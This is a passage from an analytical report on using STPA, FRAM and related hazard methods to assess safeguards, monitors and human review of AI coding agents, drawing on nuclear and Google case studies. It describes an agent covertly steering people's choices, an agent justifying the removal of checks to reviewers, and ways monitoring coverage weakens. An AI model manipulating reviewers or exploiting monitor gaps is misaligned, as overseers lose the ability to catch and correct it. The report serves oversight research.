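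The three-controller diagram omits much of what the STECA table had found. It has no safety officer, no board and nobody who writes the rules, so the analysis could not examine what happens when the person needed to pause a model does not exist. Following the recommended order would have exposed these omissions. The diagram also has only one agent, so the study covers people supervising an agent in much more depth than agents supervising one another. Yet the STECA table includes a setting in which several agents work in parallel and share their findings, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An analyst interested in how agents supervise one another would need to add the methods for teams of controllers.

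### How ordinary work can wear safeguards down

Analysts use STPA to identify how an action could be unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is based on the observation that people and machines never do a job in quite the same way twice. "Resonance" is a comparison with physics, where small vibrations can reinforce one another until something shakes apart.

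The analyst divides the work into functions, such as reviewing code. Each function can have an input, an output, preconditions that must hold before it starts, resources that it uses, controls that regulate it, and time limits. Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an input, precondition, resource, control or time limit for the other. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies in quality and timing, and what would happen if several outputs were barely acceptable on the same day.

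Carlucci and colleagues used six functions, four main and two in the background. In the main four, a developer assigns work to an agent and submits the result, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether the code goes into the shared software, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious activity. In the background, one group provides the computers and another sets the rules. Two couplings between these functions are especially important. The rules affect all four main functions at once, and the monitoring team often finishes its work after the code has gone in, so reviewers may decide without its findings. The study uses these couplings to derive four ways in which safeguards could weaken without anything failing.

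The study calls the first correlated control drift. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to permission rules, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue with false alarms, drive them all, so the safeguards weaken together. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of problems. Then 0.1 per cent get past all three (0.1³ = 0.001). If each check comes to miss 30 per cent, 2.7 per cent get through, 27 times as many. If the checks also come to miss the same problems, the figure could approach 30 per cent. A manager who saw only one of the checks would know that it was missing three times as many problems, but not how much the whole system had deteriorated.

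Replacing the model behind a company's agents can have a similar effect overnight, because the monitors and alert thresholds were set for the old model. This is most likely when staff begin using the new model before the company has finished testing it. Gradual drift would appear in monthly figures, but the mismatch between the monitors and a new model would be greatest on the first day, before there were any figures. The company therefore needs to recheck its monitors whenever the model changes, as well as on a schedule.

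The third pattern, codebase saturation, is a loop in which an agent adds code, tests and documentation to the company's shared software, then uses that software as a guide for its next task. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that every date in a database is in the same time zone. It writes code and a test that both rely on this assumption, so the test passes. The next agent takes both to be the company's usual practice and copies them. After a year the error looks like a standard, and correct code might fail the tests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's codebase by November 2026, so at least one company has the conditions for such a loop. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its tests contain the model's errors. One protection would be a set of tests that people have written from the original requirements and that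 agents cannot edit.

In the fourth pattern, which the study calls rationale-anchored review, the agent submits its code with an explanation. A reviewer who reads "this check is redundant, so I removed it" tends to confirm that the code does what the explanation describes, and may never ask whether the check was redundant. Carlucci and colleagues argue that extra time would not solve this, because even a careful reviewer has read the same explanation. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway. A company could get better evidence by planting known flaws in code and showing the agent's explanation to only half of its reviewers. If those who saw no explanation found more of the flaws, reviewers should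 read the code before the explanation.

Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic with the assumed safeguards in place and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. It is reassuring that they rejected some of the ideas the method produced, and useful that they reported them.

The four that remain are hypotheses. FRAM depends on observing how people actually work, but the study had only descriptions of how they are supposed to work. A few public statements support its picture of ordinary variation, such as Anthropic's remark that developers often approve simple commands automatically. But nobody has shown that reviews at any AI company are getting worse. The method also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job, so it does not cover an agent working against its overseers. It normally treats technology as steady and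 people as variable, an assumption that Carlucci and colleagues had to abandon for AI agents.

### Telling auditors whether the safeguards still work

Different methods lead to different requests for information. A company could answer most of the questions from STECA and STPA by publishing a fuller description of who controls what. FRAM's questions are about change over time, and a document that the company updates once a year cannot answer them. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that companies regularly report a set of operational measures, which would serve as leading indicators:

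| Measure | What a worsening figure could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that the monitors cover | Staff are using agents in new places faster than the company can monitor them |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | Stop commands are arriving later |
| Agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity | Reviewers have less time for each change |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers are approving work that they have not properly examined |
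| Number and age of exceptions to permission rules | Temporary exceptions have become permanent |

Publishing all of this could help an attacker, for example by revealing what the monitors do not cover. The proposal would therefore give the public totals or edited figures and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or a firm under contract. Carlucci and colleagues say that current AI regulation does not generally require this kind of reporting.

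Pistillo and colleagues make a similar proposal. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to draw up a reporting standard. The standard would divide the time between an agent's action and a remedy into three parts: the time until the monitor raises a flag, then until a person reviews it, then until somebody fixes the problem. This is better than a single figure, which would make OpenAI's incident look like slow monitoring. Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, which would fill some gaps in the STECA table.

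Pistillo and colleagues also propose a test that would make the other figures harder to misread. A company can shorten its response time by raising fewer alerts, which would look like progress. In the proposed test, testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto officers' X-ray screens. The test would probably overstate how well reviewers normally do, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

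The figures could also show when reviewers would be overloaded. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the reviews would take 100 weeks. A company would no doubt find more reviewers in an emergency, but a regulator would want to know how many it could find and how soon.

Confidential access works only if the company cannot decide what the auditor sees. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

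Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Jotautaitė (2026) reports in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that Apollo has announced a first pilot of this arrangement with OpenAI. Apollo would be one of the evaluators, so it has an interest in the idea. Still, an evaluator inside the company could answer questions that Carlucci and colleagues had to leave open, including who can pause a model and how long it takes to stop one.

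### Uptake by AI developers

As of early December 2026, the study seems to have no published reply, and no AI developer appears to have reported using STPA, STECA or FRAM on its own agents. In a 2026 LessWrong essay on *Engineering a Safer World*, someone who worked on loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024 recalls using one of Leveson's general diagrams there as a starting point for modelling those risks.

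The closest example from a company that develops AI is Google's work on keeping its online services running. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, report that STPA took 26 hours of engineers' time to find seven critical flaws in a design that Google had approved and was ready to release. They say that fixing the flaws prevented a major outage for every user in one region. Thomas developed part of the method and the other two work for Google, so this report comes from the method's supporters, and nobody can confirm that the outage would have happened. Still, 26 hours is short enough that a company could try the method on one control action without a large commitment.

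The training example about rolling back a service from a faulty version to the previous one would be a good place to begin. The controller is the site reliability engineer, and the feedback includes error reports and customer complaints. In the scenarios, the engineer sees the errors but works in a culture that values speed over caution, or orders the rollback during a freeze on all changes, or finds that the old version needs a database that no longer exists. An AI company could analyse the withdrawal of a model in the same way, once it had decided who was responsible for withdrawing it.

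## How far the results can be trusted

When a company analyses its AI agents with STPA, somebody else has to judge the resulting document, such as an auditor, a board or a regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* is about evaluating a hazard analysis that an applicant has submitted.

### Checking a finished analysis

A reviewer can begin with four checks that require little knowledge of the system:

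- Every hazard leads to at least one loss.
- For every control action, the analysts have considered all four types of unsafe control action, and have given a reason wherever a type does not apply.
- Every loss scenario has a requirement, or a named person has agreed in writing to leave it without one.
- The analysts have written down their assumptions, each with the name of the person who will keep checking it.

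The payments example would fail the check on control actions. The department's table lists ten of them (counting the finance manager's rules as one), so there are 40 questions to ask, four for each action, and UCA-1 to UCA-5 cover only five. That is enough for an illustration, but a real analysis would have to cover the rest. For example, no entry covers the records agent marking bank details as verified. If it does this when nobody has confirmed the number, the payments agent and the weekly summary both rely on a false record.

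These checks show that every box has been filled in, but not that the contents are any good. To test that, a reviewer can pick one control action, ask someone who works with the system to analyse it from scratch, and compare the two versions. Or the reviewer can take an incident the analysts have never heard of, perhaps from a similar company, and look for it among their scenarios.

### A blind trial on a reactor's cooling system

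The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, tried STPA on an incident in this way. Its engineers described the trial at a hearing transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

The incident involved a pump that injects cooling water into a reactor in an emergency. Steam drives the pump's turbine. The steam passes through an admission valve, which opens when the system starts, and a governor valve, which regulates the turbine's speed. During a routine test, operators pressed the start button and the system switched itself off. They tried two or three times, with the same result.

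Steam had been leaking through the closed admission valve, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The operators did not know this because the control room showed the flow of water but not the speed of the turbine. To protect the turbine against such leaks, the software closed the governor valve if the turbine reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before the software received a signal that the admission valve was opening. That signal came only when the admission valve was 17 per cent open. A turbine starting from rest could not reach 1,000 in that time, but one starting at 700 could, so the software would have closed the governor valve and cut off the water that protects the reactor.

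EPRI's Bruce Geddes gave two MIT researchers, John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, a block diagram of the system without telling them what had happened. Three days later they returned a list of things that could make it go wrong. The list included what the plant had named as the root cause, a late signal from the admission valve.

That is a good result for three days' work from a diagram, but it is only one incident, and Thomas was helping to develop the method. The match was also less exact than it sounds. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) lists 14 possible causes from the analysis, three of which would make the signal late, but they are causes of a different unsafe action, opening the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast. In the incident, the software closed the valve when it should have stayed open. None of the 14 causes is a turbine that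 is already turning before the start. An engineer who followed up the late signal would probably have worked out the rest, but would also have had 11 other causes to follow up.

Geddes told the committee that an FMEA or a fault tree would not have revealed the problem. But his team had chosen the incident and knew its cause, so they could not test the older methods under the same conditions.

John Stetkar, a committee member, objected that people designing diesel generators had bypassed protective functions like this one 50 years earlier, so an experienced designer would not have made the mistake. He also said that a person still has to judge every row of a context table, and will lose interest long before the end of a big one. Thomas agreed that the judgement depends on the analyst, but replied that the table guides an expert's thinking more than a fault tree does, and that this one could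 be reduced to about seven rows. Stetkar's point about experience suggests a fairer trial, in which some engineers use STPA, some use FMEA or fault trees, and some use no formal method.

In another of EPRI's cases, HAZOP, the part-by-part study that Carlucci and colleagues rejected for their AI company, was the useful method. A power plant had shut down after losing some of the pumps that cool its condenser. Technicians replacing a faulty communication module had dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board that the modules plug into and disabled a second module. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half. EPRI's engineers, some with 30 years' experience of FMEA, had not listed a failure of that board in their FMEA. A fault tree showed that losing both modules would stop the plant, and a HAZOP led by a trained facilitator showed how a single fault could disable both.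 The engineers already knew what had happened, so this trial was not blind.

EPRI concluded that no single method was likely to be both thorough and affordable, and recommended combining them. A later NRC record of EPRI's work lists four main approaches: event trees (which trace what could follow from an initial fault), two kinds of FMEA, and STPA. The same advice suits a company that runs AI agents, because its servers, networks and backups still break in ordinary ways, which FMEA handles well.

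### Google's results and what they cost

In an article published by the computing association USENIX, Google's reliability engineers report that each analysis takes some weeks of engineering time and that they have found hundreds of scenarios before any caused an outage. They do not say how many were serious or how many an ordinary design review would have caught.

The article's worked example is a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service is not using it all. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a quota to match. The system held the change for several weeks so that a person could step in, but it never notified anyone. The change then took effect and caused a major outage. The article explains how STPA points to the faulty figure, but this is easier to show after an outage than before one.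 The example is most useful as a warning to anyone who relies on a delay, like the hold on payments in requirement R-2, because a delay protects nobody unless someone learns what is being held.

Smaller analyses are possible. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) covers a programme that selects training material on generative AI for Google's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week for about four months, or roughly 50 hours in total (3 people × 17 weeks). They described the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

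These figures leave out the time it takes to learn the method. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes several years of trying to train enough people. Google began in 2021 with a class of 40. A later two-day workshop covered only control structures, but two days was still too short, mainly because participants found it hard to judge how much detail to draw. Seven people each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, about half of those registered came, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google has since been building a recorded course with homework.

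In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, engineers discuss adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Even an enthusiastic user with plenty of money evidently finds the full method expensive. A small company would probably get more from hiring an experienced facilitator to analyse its most dangerous control action than from sending its staff on a course. When beginners have done the analysis, a reviewer should check the control structure most carefully, because Google's staff found that part difficult.

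### Ranking problems without probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is. This is awkward for a manager who can fix only three of thirty problems, or for a regulator whose rules set a maximum accident rate. Leveson distrusts such estimates, so she ranks leading indicators by severity instead.

The cooling system example supports her argument up to a point. The software switched the system off whenever the turbine was already turning fast enough, so a failure rate for the software would have meant very little. But the admission valve is hardware, and a plant could use its maintenance records to estimate how often such valves leak that badly. Analysts can therefore use STPA to find a scenario and then estimate how often its conditions occur.

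NEI 20-07, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, combines STPA with a nuclear plant's existing risk calculations. Engineers use the calculations to set a target for reducing risk, and carry out the first three steps of STPA. In step four, they write loss scenarios and score how well the planned controls would prevent or limit each one. They then compare the scores with a benchmark that depends on the target. The scores are judgements rather than probabilities, so engineers can put more effort into the bigger risks without guessing the chance of a software flaw. An AI company would find this hard to copy at present because it has no equivalent risk calculations from which to set the target.

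### Proving that nothing is missing

Nobody can prove that an analysis is complete. Analysts can overlook contexts and causes, and they may run out of time. EPRI's report covers one of the cooling system's four control actions. Geddes said the report would have run to 500 or 600 pages if his team had completed every method on every example.

Supporters of STPA can fairly answer that every method has this weakness, and that EPRI's list omitted the failed circuit board despite 30 years' experience of FMEA. When analysts call their work complete, a reviewer should take this to mean that they followed the whole procedure, and should ask how they looked for omissions. One way is to have two teams analyse the same system separately, as researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute did in 2026 as part of a study of deliberate attacks.

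### Deliberate attackers

STPA was designed to prevent accidents rather than attacks, in which the attacker chooses the conditions. A version called STPA-Sec keeps the same steps, but in step four analysts also ask how somebody could deliberately cause each unsafe control action. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one remedy may prevent both. In the payments department, clearing the "verified" mark after every edit would stop a forged letter from working and also catch an honest typing error.

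They also argue that people who test generative AI for security tend to attack the model alone and overlook the harm the whole system could do. To test a broader approach, they ran a wargame about a group of drones guarding a military base. One person supervises the drones through an AI agent, and a computer vision model looks for intruders. The defending team used STPA-Sec on the real design. The attacking team did not know the design, so it used a method of Poh's to work out which responsibilities any such system must have, such as avoiding obstacles and deciding what to report. All five responsibilities the attackers identified existed in the defenders' system.

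The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52 per cent), and ten (48 per cent) were at least partly successful. Dressing as friendly forces failed because the defenders had already given their own side electronically readable tags. Another attack succeeded because the drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous, which, like the rule that protected the turbine, is sensible in most circumstances. A decoy could therefore draw a drone away from its route, and the defenders had no defence against this.

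Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The defenders in the wargame anticipated ten, but no team defended the same system without STPA-Sec, so it is unclear how much the method helped. Both sides also used versions of the same method, so they may have missed the same attacks. Some outcomes still need confirming, since the researchers concluded that an attack on the vision model would require practical testing.

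The exercise also shows how far two teams of analysts can differ, which is rarely measured. They listed the same four losses, although the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put sensitive information first. The defenders had seven hazards and the attackers had six. Five of the attackers' hazards matched the defenders' list, sometimes with one hazard covering two of the defenders' entries. The sixth, that a drone becomes uncontrollable, was missing from the defenders' list, which is a serious omission for drones that take orders through an AI agent. Using a second team for step one would add little work, because the lists are short, and could catch omissions that would affect every later step.

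### Teams that rearrange themselves

A control structure diagram shows who controls whom at the time it is drawn, but a team of AI agents may add members or change supervisors many times a day, so the diagram can quickly become outdated. STPA also assumes that analysts can identify most dangerous situations while designing a system. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that this assumption no longer holds for systems that keep adapting, and sees this as a deeper problem than outdated diagrams.

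One of Harel's examples is a 2001 friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan. Somebody changed the battery in a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a target. The unit restarted in a different mode and gave its own position instead. It was working as designed, but its mode no longer matched what people were using it for.

In Harel's proposal, system-theoretic process design (STPD), designers define a limited number of operating situations and decide what each component may do in each one. While the system runs, a shared record shows which situation applies, and the system blocks any action not allowed in that situation. When the situation changes, every component goes into a restricted safe mode until all have confirmed the change. The system also goes into safe mode if none of the defined situations applies.

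In the payments department, the finance manager lowered the approval limit to 5,000 euros, but the payments agent kept using the old one. Under STPD, the agent could not have released more money until it had confirmed the new limit.

A person or system has to decide which situation applies, and because the components share one record, a wrong decision will make them all wrong together. A team that rearranged itself every few minutes might also spend much of its time in safe mode. Harel accepts that keeping the components synchronised could cause delays, and that STPD would not deal with software bugs, faulty sensors or cyberattacks. STPD has not yet been formally defined or tested.

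Harel overstates part of his case against STPA. He objects that the number of possible states grows too fast for anyone to analyse them all, but analysts can cover many states with one rule, as Thomas does. Analysts using STPA-Teaming also consider what happens when members join or supervisors change. A company could reduce the problem by limiting how its agents may rearrange themselves. For example, it could refuse a new payments agent access to the bank until somebody has added the agent to the control structure and checked what it shares with the others. That would slow the team down, but it would keep the analysis accurate.

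### Language models as analysts

Software could do some of the clerical work before language models existed. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* applies such software to a valve that shuts off the steam from a nuclear plant's steam generator. The program lists 16 contexts and marks the hazardous ones using three rules from the engineers. It then compares the results for closing the valve and for leaving it open. In seven contexts both are hazardous, because a pipe or tube has ruptured and the other cooling systems are inadequate, so a person has to decide which is worse. Every answer the program gives follows from a rule that somebody wrote. A language model can also propose the losses, the controllers and the rules, and its proposals may contain errors that did not come from an engineer.

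Researchers have since used language models to draft analyses, complete unfinished ones and track the links between their parts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a paper from July 2026, describes a tool that uses a language model to draft the losses, hazards, control structure, unsafe control actions and constraints. (Cody Fleming, who developed STECA, is a co-author.) Once the model has proposed a control structure, an ordinary program creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. The tool then runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague constraints and unverified safety standards, and it will not export a report with errors unless an engineer records a reason.

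The slots for the four types of unsafe control action guarantee that an analysis will pass the check on those types, but they also make the check much less informative, because a language model can always fill a slot. The tool also stops before loss scenarios, the step where Thomas and Antoine found the late signal.

The researchers tried five models on a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. A longer list is not necessarily better, because an engineer has to check each entry. If each takes three minutes, 183 entries take about nine hours and 45 take just over two. Most of the five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures are of limited use to anyone choosing a model now. The fourfold difference is still a good reason to record which model produced an analysis.

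They then applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, including their own, and arrived at 29 principles. Of these, 21 are about the content of an analysis, such as making every constraint measurable. The other eight are about running the tool, such as treating the description of a system as untrusted input because someone could have tampered with it.

To test whether the principles followed from the analysis, the researchers had models analyse the tool from its own description and searched the results for wording linked to each principle. A strong pair of models covered 18 of the 21 principles in one group and all eight in the other, while a weaker pair covered 12 and three. The strong pair did almost as well on a code-review assistant, with 17 and eight. All these models had the 29 principles in their instructions, which makes the result much less impressive. But the instructions cannot be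 the whole explanation, because the weaker pair covered six of the eight when it was given no principles, and none of the eight when it analysed the three hardware systems with all 29.

In an earlier run, models appeared to cover all eight principles only when they had the fullest instructions, but the researchers report that this pattern disappeared when they repeated the run with fixed settings. They also found that the search depends on length. A 66-word description of the tool led to four of the principles, and a 490-word description of the same components led to all eight. Another language model that judged the same analyses agreed only moderately with the search (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

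The principles changed what models wrote. The researchers prepared 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, such as invented standards or overconfident conclusions, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding the 21 principles on content raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is useful to anyone writing instructions for such a tool, but the scoring rewarded much the same habits that the principles prescribe, so the higher scores do not show that the models found more of the real hazards.

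No practising safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses, so the study cannot show how they compare with an expert's. The researchers call such scoring the most important outside check still missing. Engineers and models could each analyse the same unfamiliar system, and other engineers could then judge the mixed, unlabelled findings for which hazards are real and what each side missed. EPRI's cooling system would no longer work as the test, because the hearing transcript is public and the answer may be in a model's training data.
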